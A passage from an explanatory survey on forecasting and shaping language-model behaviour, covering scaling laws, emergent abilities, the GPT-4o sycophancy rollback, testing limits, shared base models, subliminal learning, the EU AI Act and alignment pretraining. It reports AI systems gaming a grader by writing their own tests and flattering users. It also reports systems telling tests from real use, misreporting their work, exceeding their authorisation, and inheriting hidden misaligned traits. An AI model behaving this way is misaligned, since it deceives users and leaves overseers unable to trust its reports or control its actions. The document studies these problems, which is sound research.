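| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1%, then 50.5% | 64.0%, then 6.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, exploiting tests | 69.0%, then 69.5% | 74.2%, then 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exploiting tests | 87.9%, then 87.1% | 86.7%, then 24.5% |

The penalty specifies that behaviour under the default prompt should stay the same, which the fine-tuning examples did not. It needs no list of the habits that might spread, which is its main advantage over filtering out goblins after someone has noticed them. It also reduced how much habits spread to prompts it did not cover.

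When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty in reinforcement learning, it also suppressed the behaviour under the training prompt, which they had not aimed for in fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could exploit by defining its own test. After ordinary training, the model did this in 42 to 55 per cent of responses, depending on the prompt, and in 53.6 per cent even when the prompt forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt. They suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the exploit, so training rewarded it less often. An ordinary divergence penalty under the training prompt also eliminated the cheating, but accuracy improved less. Inoculation prompting left cheating at 23 to 45 per cent.

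These experiments used small models and fixed system prompts. In a real conversation, earlier messages and documents also add to the context, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the same relation holds there. They also say that a training prompt's distance from the default persona can be used to rank prompts by how far a behaviour is likely to spread from each, but not to predict how often it will appear elsewhere.

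## Can behaviour be predicted before a model is trained or released?

Developers can forecast a large model's pretraining loss quite accurately before they train it. They need a forecast because such a run usually costs too much to repeat. The usual method is to train many small models, fit a formula to their losses and extrapolate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) published the best-known formula of this kind, or scaling law, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

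L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the entropy of the text, and no model's loss can fall below it. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters.

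Their published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points on a graph, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Rounding explained part of the error, and the fitting program had also stopped too early. Their own fit gave

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

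Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters. They predicted that Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size trained on more than four times as much text, would do better with about the same amount of computation. The corrected formula gives the following losses.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
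|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The result overturned earlier advice, also based on a scaling law, to use most of any extra computation for larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, and Besiroglu and colleagues confirmed this with the corrected constants.

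The formula is less reliable when predicting far beyond the runs used to fit it. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted it to the runs in the same data that used less computation, then used it to predict the losses of larger runs, which needed up to 50 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. Its predictions were noticeably worse than its fit to the full data. Their own formula, which also accounts for how many examples the model processes between updates, predicted losses well at up to 1,000 times the computation of the runs used to fit it. They tested it on models of up to 2 billion parameters.

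### Ten tokens in a row

A forecast of average loss doesn't directly indicate what a model will be able to do. The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 0.026 nats per token, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

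| Accuracy per token | Success on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the success rate on the whole answer rises more than fivefold. A developer who counted only fully correct answers might see no sign of an ability in small models and then what looks like a new ability in a larger one.

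Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

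Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness came from the researchers' choice of metric. According to Quanta Magazine, they rescored addition problems to give partial credit and found that larger models got steadily more of the digits right, with no sudden jump.

The two papers partly agree, since Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that small models assigned more and more probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely right. They also couldn't use these probabilities to predict the scale at which a score would rise.

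Later work supports a position between the two. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold, even with a continuous metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during single training runs. Zhao and colleagues rescored their addition models by the highest loss on any token of the answer, a continuous measure, and the different seeds still formed separate clusters. When results cluster like this, an accurate forecast of the average may not describe any model a developer could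 get.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is most useful for forecasting, because a smooth measure can show progress that a strict one misses. The strict measure still matters. A pharmacist can't use a dose with one wrong digit, so for this purpose the ability really does appear late. The smooth measure helps only if someone has thought of the task and tested small models on it.

### Multiple choice

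Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even when each answer is a single token and errors can't accumulate across it. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the steps that turn probabilities into a score. The calculation starts with the probability of the correct option among all possible tokens. It then discards every token except the options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Finally, it gives a point if the correct option is the most likely. The last two steps depend on the wrong options as well as the right one, as in this invented example.

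| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 50% | 42% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model's loss on the correct answer is 0.69 nats lower, but it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a developer would also have to predict how scale changes the probability of each plausible wrong answer.

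In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data to see how often such forecasts work. They found predictable improvement in only 39 per cent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

Other researchers report a much closer relationship between loss and performance. In *ShapleyLaw* (2026), a study of multilingual pretraining, the correlation between loss and accuracy on six English tasks ranged from −0.909 to −0.997. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes performed equally well at the same loss if they had the same corpus, tokenisation and architecture. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise reports that, for a fixed corpus, a single noisy curve relates loss to performance on each task, although the curve is not always predictable and sometimes changes direction.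 Liu and colleagues' finding that larger models did better at almost the same loss seems to conflict with these results, but they used simplified text and trained close to the minimum possible loss, where there can be little difference in loss between models. For ordinary language models, loss seems to be a useful guide to ability when the training data stay the same, but a much weaker one when the developer changes them.

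The best recent forecasts use more information than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve. The method also worked on model families and tasks that were absent from its training data. Because it extrapolates from accuracy measured earlier in training, it is more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

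Post-training also makes behaviour harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can substantially change a model's scores even when pretraining compute stays the same. Two companies could therefore start from equally good base models and release products with quite different abilities.

### Too much pretraining

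Developers could forecast the pretraining loss perfectly and still not know how good the adapted model will be. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company also pays to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models far beyond this ratio because small models are cheaper to run. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter.

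*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) reports a possible drawback of this practice. It compares versions of OLMo-1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, after pretraining on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The version with more pretraining was the better base model, but after the same instruction tuning it did more than 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks. Springer and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues, so that parameter changes of the same size during fine-tuning do more damage to what it has already learned.

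Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra training kept improving a model's representations after its loss had stopped falling. Their test left the pretrained model unchanged, so it would not have detected greater sensitivity to fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues worked with small models, and more pretraining may start to hurt at a different point in larger ones.

Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in particle physics in *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science*. They trained models on simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce in an accelerator. They pretrained one model, with 51 million parameters, to classify jets into ten types, saved 22 versions during pretraining, and fine-tuned each to pick out jets produced by top quarks. The last column shows how many ordinary jets each fine-tuned version correctly rejected for each one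 it mistook for a top jet.

| Pretraining step | Pretraining loss | Loss after fine-tuning | Ordinary jets per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.7666 | 0.1524 | 1,697 |
| 87,949 | 0.4102 | 0.1411 | 3,106 |
| 161,191 | 0.4033 | 0.1422 | 2,969 |
| 261,347 | 0.4185 | 0.1431 | 2,524 |

Between the second and third rows, the pretraining loss fell but the results after fine-tuning got worse. By the last row the pretraining loss was rising too, so overfitting can explain that part of the decline in fine-tuned results.

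The evidence has several weaknesses. Elsharkawy and colleagues fine-tuned each version only once, and the number of jets per mistake varied a good deal between versions. The loss after fine-tuning rose more steadily, so chance is a less likely explanation. The decline was also much less clear when they added a second pretraining task, generating jets. And this model learned from labels, unlike a language model. Over all of pretraining, the losses before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.96, or 0.90 with the second task. Pretraining loss was therefore a good guide to broad progress but a poor way to choose among the later versions, as a developer must near the end of a run.

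### Ability and conduct

All of these forecasts concern ability, meaning how well a model does a task when asked. A developer also needs to know about its conduct, such as whether it flatters users, admits ignorance or follows harmful requests. No comparable law seems to predict conduct from the scale of pretraining.

Behaviour is harder to predict than ability partly because pretraining rewards ability much more consistently than any particular conduct. A model that can do arithmetic is better at predicting the text of worked sums, so arithmetic tends to improve as the loss falls. But a model with a lower loss is better at continuing both flattering and blunt reviews, so the loss doesn't indicate whether the finished assistant will be flattering or blunt.

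TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, measures something between ability and conduct. Wei and colleagues report that no GPT-3 model beat chance on it. The smaller Gopher models did not either, but the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 per cent above chance. The test's creators had selected questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong, which may explain some of the difference between the two families. Even so, in both families, the small models' scores gave no indication of how the largest would do.

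Mukherjee and colleagues' line relating two subjects predicts behaviour, but only from misbehaviour already measured in a fine-tuned model. To learn how a new product will behave, a developer mostly has to build the model and test it.

### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The company published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

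OpenAI had made several changes at once, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

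The update passed through several kinds of checks before its release:

- Automated evaluations of abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- In a trial that compared the old and new versions, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their concerns were about its tone and style, and hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

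OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company went ahead based on the evaluations and the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

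The user trial was not an independent check, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, training on their approval makes a model more agreeable, and the model then scores better in a trial that measures approval. A larger trial would have produced the same misleading result with less statistical uncertainty. A direct test for sycophancy might have revealed the problem, for instance by having users with opposite opinions ask the same question and checking whether the model agreed with both.

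These are OpenAI's own accounts, and they don't include an experiment that removed each change in turn, so the exact cause remains uncertain. OpenAI later said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when other measures looked good, and would give more weight to testers' impressions.

### What a finite test can establish

Adding a test for sycophancy deals with one known problem, but nobody can test everything people might type into a general-purpose assistant. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token messages. Most are gibberish, but real conversations are far longer than 20 tokens.

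A developer therefore has to test a sample. If a model fails in a fraction r of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 10,000 tests and a failure rate of 0.03 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. So after 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.03 per cent.

A failure rate of 0.03 per cent may be too high for a popular product. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each had one conversation a week with the same model, that rate would mean 210,000 failures a week. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 700 million conversations, the developer would need about 2.1 billion tests without a failure.

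The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of future use, but nobody has such a sample before a release. Conversations with an earlier model are the nearest substitute, though people may use a new model differently. The calculation further assumes that whoever scores the tests recognises a failure, and the users who liked the GPT-4o update did not recognise its behaviour as one.

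Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. More tests of the same kind would not solve this, because they would also measure behaviour under test conditions.

Testing can still reveal a lot. A single failure proves that a model can fail in that way. Running the same prompts on two versions of a model can show whether an update has made a known problem worse, even if the prompts don't represent everything users do. Releasing a model to a small group first gives developers a sample of real use and limits how many people a failure affects.

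Developers can also make a product easier to test by restricting what it accepts. Suppose a pharmacy's dosing tool uses a language model but lets staff enter only one of 2,000 medicines and one of 50 age groups, which makes 100,000 possible inputs. If the model always gives its most likely answer, the developer can run every input before release and have a pharmacist check the results.

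## What do downstream developers inherit from a base model?

The company that makes a pharmacy's dosing tool probably didn't train the language model inside it. The company is a downstream developer, so other people chose the model's training data, its random seed and most of its post-training. Many other products may rely on the same model. In November 2026, Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news report, listed Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the developer platform Foundry among the services offering OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models. If a model handles a type of request badly, every product built on it may handle that type badly too. The 2021 Stanford report that named foundation models called this sameness homogenization.

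### Rejected by everyone

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, give the example of software that screens job applications. An applicant whom one company's software misjudges can apply elsewhere, but that won't help if every company uses the same software. They call it a systemic failure when every system fails the same person, and measure homogenization as

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

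The denominator is the share of people whom all the systems would fail if their failures were independent. If three systems each fail 20 per cent of people, all three would fail 0.8 per cent by chance. If all three actually fail 4 per cent, H is 5. If the systems are identical, they all fail the same 20 per cent and H is 25.

Dividing by the expected rate keeps the measure from simply tracking accuracy, but H can be high even when few people are affected. For example, three identical systems that each fail 1 per cent of people have an H of 10,000. Readers therefore need to know the number of people affected as well as the ratio.

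Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data raises H by training simple models on German credit records and US census data. With the census data, for example, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another their income relative to the poverty line, and another whether they had health insurance. The researchers compared models that all learned from the same people's records with models that each learned from a separate sample of the same population.

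Sharing the records generally made failures more concentrated, but error rates were nearly identical in both conditions, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. There were exceptions, partly because so few people are failed by every model that the measure is unstable. In the census experiments, failures also clustered more on individuals than on racial groups, so an audit that compared only group averages could miss people whom every system failed.

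Bommasani and colleagues trained one classifier to detect earrings in photographs of celebrities and another to detect necklaces. They either built both on CLIP, a shared foundation model, or trained both from scratch on the celebrity photographs, using the same architecture. The two classifiers' failures overlapped most when both were trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept the classifiers built on it from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs.

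The method of adaptation also mattered. Linear probing, which fits a simple classifier to CLIP's unchanged internal features, gave more homogeneous results than fine-tuning all of CLIP's parameters. The same was true of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, across four text-classification tasks. But the number of parameters left unchanged doesn't fully explain the pattern. The BitFit method leaves 99.92 per cent of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, yet its failures were about as homogeneous as those from full fine-tuning.

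These classifiers predate the current generation of chatbots, and the text tasks had no people in common, so that comparison covered only groups. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture tended to agree more. But larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither, so a company that switches provider to avoid a competitor's mistakes may still inherit many of them.

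### Does fine-tuning remove a bias?

Homogenization would be easier to predict if a base model's faults passed unchanged into everything built on it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether faults pass on this way, an idea they call the bias transfer hypothesis. They altered some pretrained language models to reduce stereotypes, then fine-tuned both altered and unaltered models to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments.

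Those changes did little to reduce discrimination by the finished classifiers. A regression analysis suggested that bias in the fine-tuning data explained the differences between groups better than bias in the pretrained model did. A developer who starts from a carefully cleaned model can therefore put the bias back by fine-tuning it on a biased dataset.

Pretraining still had some influence. Steed and colleagues tried a simple correction, changing how often certain words appeared with certain labels in the fine-tuning data, but it was ineffective when the model had been pretrained. Salman, Jain and colleagues found stronger evidence of inheritance in image classifiers in *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022). Biases from pretraining could survive fine-tuning even when the new dataset had been deliberately balanced to remove them.

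Many current products use a prompt and no fine-tuning, so no new training data changes what the model has already learned. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) compared gender bias in pretrained Mistral, Falcon and Llama models with bias in the same models' answers when prompted to say whom a pronoun referred to. The correlation was at least 0.94, and at least 0.92 when the prompt asked for fair or biased behaviour.

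Together, these studies and the work on linear probing suggest that the more a developer changes a model, the less its original biases determine the result. But the research on fine-tuning mostly concerns classifiers, each trained on a dataset that covers its single narrow task. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on 5,000 polite customer-service replies has supplied no data on most of the subjects its customers might raise, so on those subjects the chatbot still depends largely on its earlier training.

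### A trait carried by numbers

Developers often fine-tune one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher), because this is cheaper than paying people to write examples. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from text that has no apparent connection to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example of the method. The teacher is prompted to be obsessed with cats, but its task is to continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". The student trains only on the numbers, yet when later asked for its favourite animal, it may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

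In one of the original experiments, a small version of GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training, and about 60 per cent of the time after training on numbers from a copy of itself that favoured owls. Misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

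Traits mostly did not pass from teacher to student when the two came from different base models. They could pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but Cloud and colleagues report that these two models started from the same parameters.

They also prove a result that helps to explain why the starting point matters. Let both models start with parameters θ₀, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change Δ. For a prompt x, the matrix J describes how the model's outputs change as each parameter changes. The teacher's output on x then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One step of training the student to match that output, using squared error and a learning rate η, changes its parameters by approximately

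ηJᵀJΔ

To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, take the product of the two changes:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

The right side is a squared length multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. Whatever the topic of x, a small enough step either moves the student partly towards the teacher or leaves it no further away in that direction. If the teacher got its preference for owls through gradient descent on some loss, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also tends to lower the student's loss on that same measure.

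A simplified network with one trainable parameter, w, illustrates this. Its score for a certain number is w, its score for "owl" is 2w, and w starts at 1. Training the teacher to favour owls raises w to 1.1, which raises its number score to 1.1 and its owl score to 2.2. A student with the same starting network that is trained to match the teacher's number score also ends up with w = 1.1, and so with the higher owl score. But if another network's owl score is −2w, matching the same number score lowers its owl score from −2 to −2.2. The numbers carry information about the trait only for a student whose parameters connect the number and owl scores in the same way as the teacher's.

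The proof concerns the direction of a small step, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. Researchers have since disagreed about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. The proof doesn't require LoRA, but the effect could still be too weak to notice without it. The paper studies open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Customers of that service therefore can't tell how far the finding applies to their own models.

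A student may also acquire more than one trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how much training on a teacher's output raises the log-probability of different answers to questions such as "What's your favorite color?" Related traits tended to rise together, and became more distinct from one another as training went on. However, a large rise in log-probability can change very few answers. An answer that goes from one chance in 10,000 to one in 1,000 gains 2.3 nats, but users will still rarely see it.

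The main difficulty for developers is that reading the training data may not reveal the trait. Someone searching OpenAI's fine-tuning data for goblins could find them, but the number sequences contain no mention of owls. Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's reduces the risk of passing on such hidden traits, but the student can still copy habits that are visible in the text, such as a liking for goblins.

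### When the developer is its own customer

Companies that pretrain their own models are also downstream of a base model, because each new round of post-training starts from parameters that an earlier stage has fixed. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (Mundt, Ovalle et al., 2025) compares the trained model to a baked cake, which a baker can decorate but can't easily remake with different ingredients. The comparison makes later training seem too superficial, since post-training can create abilities as well as bring them out, but it is right that the base is hard to remake. Olmo 3's base training took several times as long as its post-training, so a developer who dislikes the finished model has a strong reason to keep the base and repeat only the post-training.

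In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company's own testing found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

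OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable systems and only recently resumed it. That would leave little time to pretrain a new base, though OpenAI might already have had another one. Bloomberg doesn't report whether GPT-6.2 uses the same base as GPT-6.1.

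According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.1 had a similar problem. A shared base model could explain the similarity, but so could a similar reward in post-training, such as one that favoured reports of success.

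A laboratory could distinguish these explanations by applying the same post-training to two base models, and two kinds of post-training to the same base model. If the fault appeared with one base model under both kinds of post-training, but not with the other base model, the base model would more likely be the cause. A downstream company can't run this experiment if it doesn't have access to the base model.

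### Three kinds of access

Downstream developers can check different things depending on how they get the model. With an application programming interface (API), their software sends requests to a model on the provider's computers. A fine-tuning service also lets them train a version of the model on their own data, but the provider still hosts that version. With open weights, they download the parameters and can run the model themselves. The table shows what each arrangement usually allows.

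| | API | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examine internal activity | No | No | Yes |
| Examine pretraining data | No | No | Only if the provider releases it |
| Change the prompt and connected tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change parameters | No | By the provider's methods | By any method |
| Keep using the same version | Until the provider retires it | Until the provider retires it | Indefinitely |

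With open weights, a developer can run some of the experiments from earlier research. It could remove the directions of activity associated with a reckless persona, as Nadaf did, or add a penalty that keeps a trained habit from spreading to other prompts. A fine-tuning service allows such a penalty only if the provider offers it. But even with open weights, a developer has the result of just one pretraining run. To find out which behaviours another seed would have changed, it would have to pay for another run.

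When developers use a model through an API, the provider also controls updates. A new version may behave differently even if it is better overall. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* compares OpenAI's advice for successive models. GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists, tables and detailed formatting, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default. OpenAI therefore suggests that developers reconsider instructions such as "be concise". An instruction that worked well for the old model could make the new model's answers too short.

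When the user's intention is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may now propose a next step and wait for confirmation. That is sensible in a conversation, but a program running unattended overnight might make no progress until morning. Developers can instruct the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and continue, but only if they know the default has changed. Search Engine Journal also reports that, from GPT-6.2 onwards, the API discards the model's earlier reasoning if the developer's software has edited the previous conversation. A product that trims old messages to save money could therefore lose reasoning that later steps rely on.

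A provider may update a model without changing its name. In October 2026, OpenAI published safety results for an update to two existing models under the title *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Developers can often avoid an unplanned change by specifying a dated version in their requests, but only until the provider retires that version.

An older case shows why developers need to test their own product after an update rather than rely on general reports that a model has improved or declined. Mundt and colleagues cite research that found ChatGPT had become worse at identifying prime numbers and writing simple code between spring and June 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the tests had mistaken changes in behaviour for lost ability. The original test of prime numbers contained only primes. The earlier model tended to answer "prime" and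 the later one "not prime", so neither was working it out. The later model had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, so a test that ran the raw output failed.

The objection is convincing about ability, but a product that ran the raw output would have stopped working either way. A change of model is especially likely to break requirements that the prompt leaves unstated, so it helps to record what the product needs from its model, including requirements the current model meets without being told to, and to test each of them before switching.

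### Who is responsible under EU law

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide models and companies that build systems with them. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model resembles the Stanford definition of a foundation model. The model must display "significant generality", be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into various downstream systems. The Act mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data as an example, but doesn't require it.

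The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. It must also give downstream developers enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. Some of the documentation duties don't apply to free and open-source models unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The company that builds a product on the model has its own duties, which depend mainly on what the product is for.

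In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that distinguish a model's provider from downstream developers. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the main pretraining run and includes any later training by the same provider. OpenAI, for example, can't escape responsibility for a fault by tracing it to an earlier stage of its own training.

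A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification. If it doesn't know how much compute the original took, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold (10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model).

Few companies that fine-tune a model will come near this limit. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. To use a third as much compute, a company would have to fine-tune the whole model on about 1.8 trillion tokens.

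Compute is fairly easy to calculate, but it is a poor measure of how much a modification changes behaviour. Training on six thousand examples of insecure code made GPT-4o give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. If each example had 500 tokens, training Olmo 3 on a dataset of that size would use about 1/600,000 of the compute limit. A company that did this would still be responsible for its product under the rules for AI systems, but would not become the provider of a new general-purpose model.

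The duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a downstream developer using one of those models may not yet have the documentation the Act requires.

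## Can behaviour be specified during pretraining instead?

A company that fine-tunes another company's model has to start from the base it receives, but the company that trains the base could build more of its intentions into it during pretraining. It could change the training data, label the data to mark what it approves of, or change the architecture so that instructions enter the network separately from text. Post-training accounts for less than one per cent of the tokens in the examples given earlier, and later training can erode what post-training teaches, so behaviour taught during pretraining might last longer.

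### Stories about AI

Web text includes many accounts of AI going wrong, from science fiction to research on deceptive models. A base model prompted with "You are an AI assistant" predicts how such a character would act based partly on these accounts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing these accounts changes the model's behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*. They define the alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws from when prompted with a particular persona.

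The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Only the material about AI differed. One model had ordinary data, and another had data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

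Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. Tice and colleagues took 2,671 questions from articles and other writing on AI safety. For each of these, language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, such as news stories and film plots, in which an AI faces a similar choice. Another 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect extended to new situations.

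The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns are for the same models after identical post-training, with a system prompt to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
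| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

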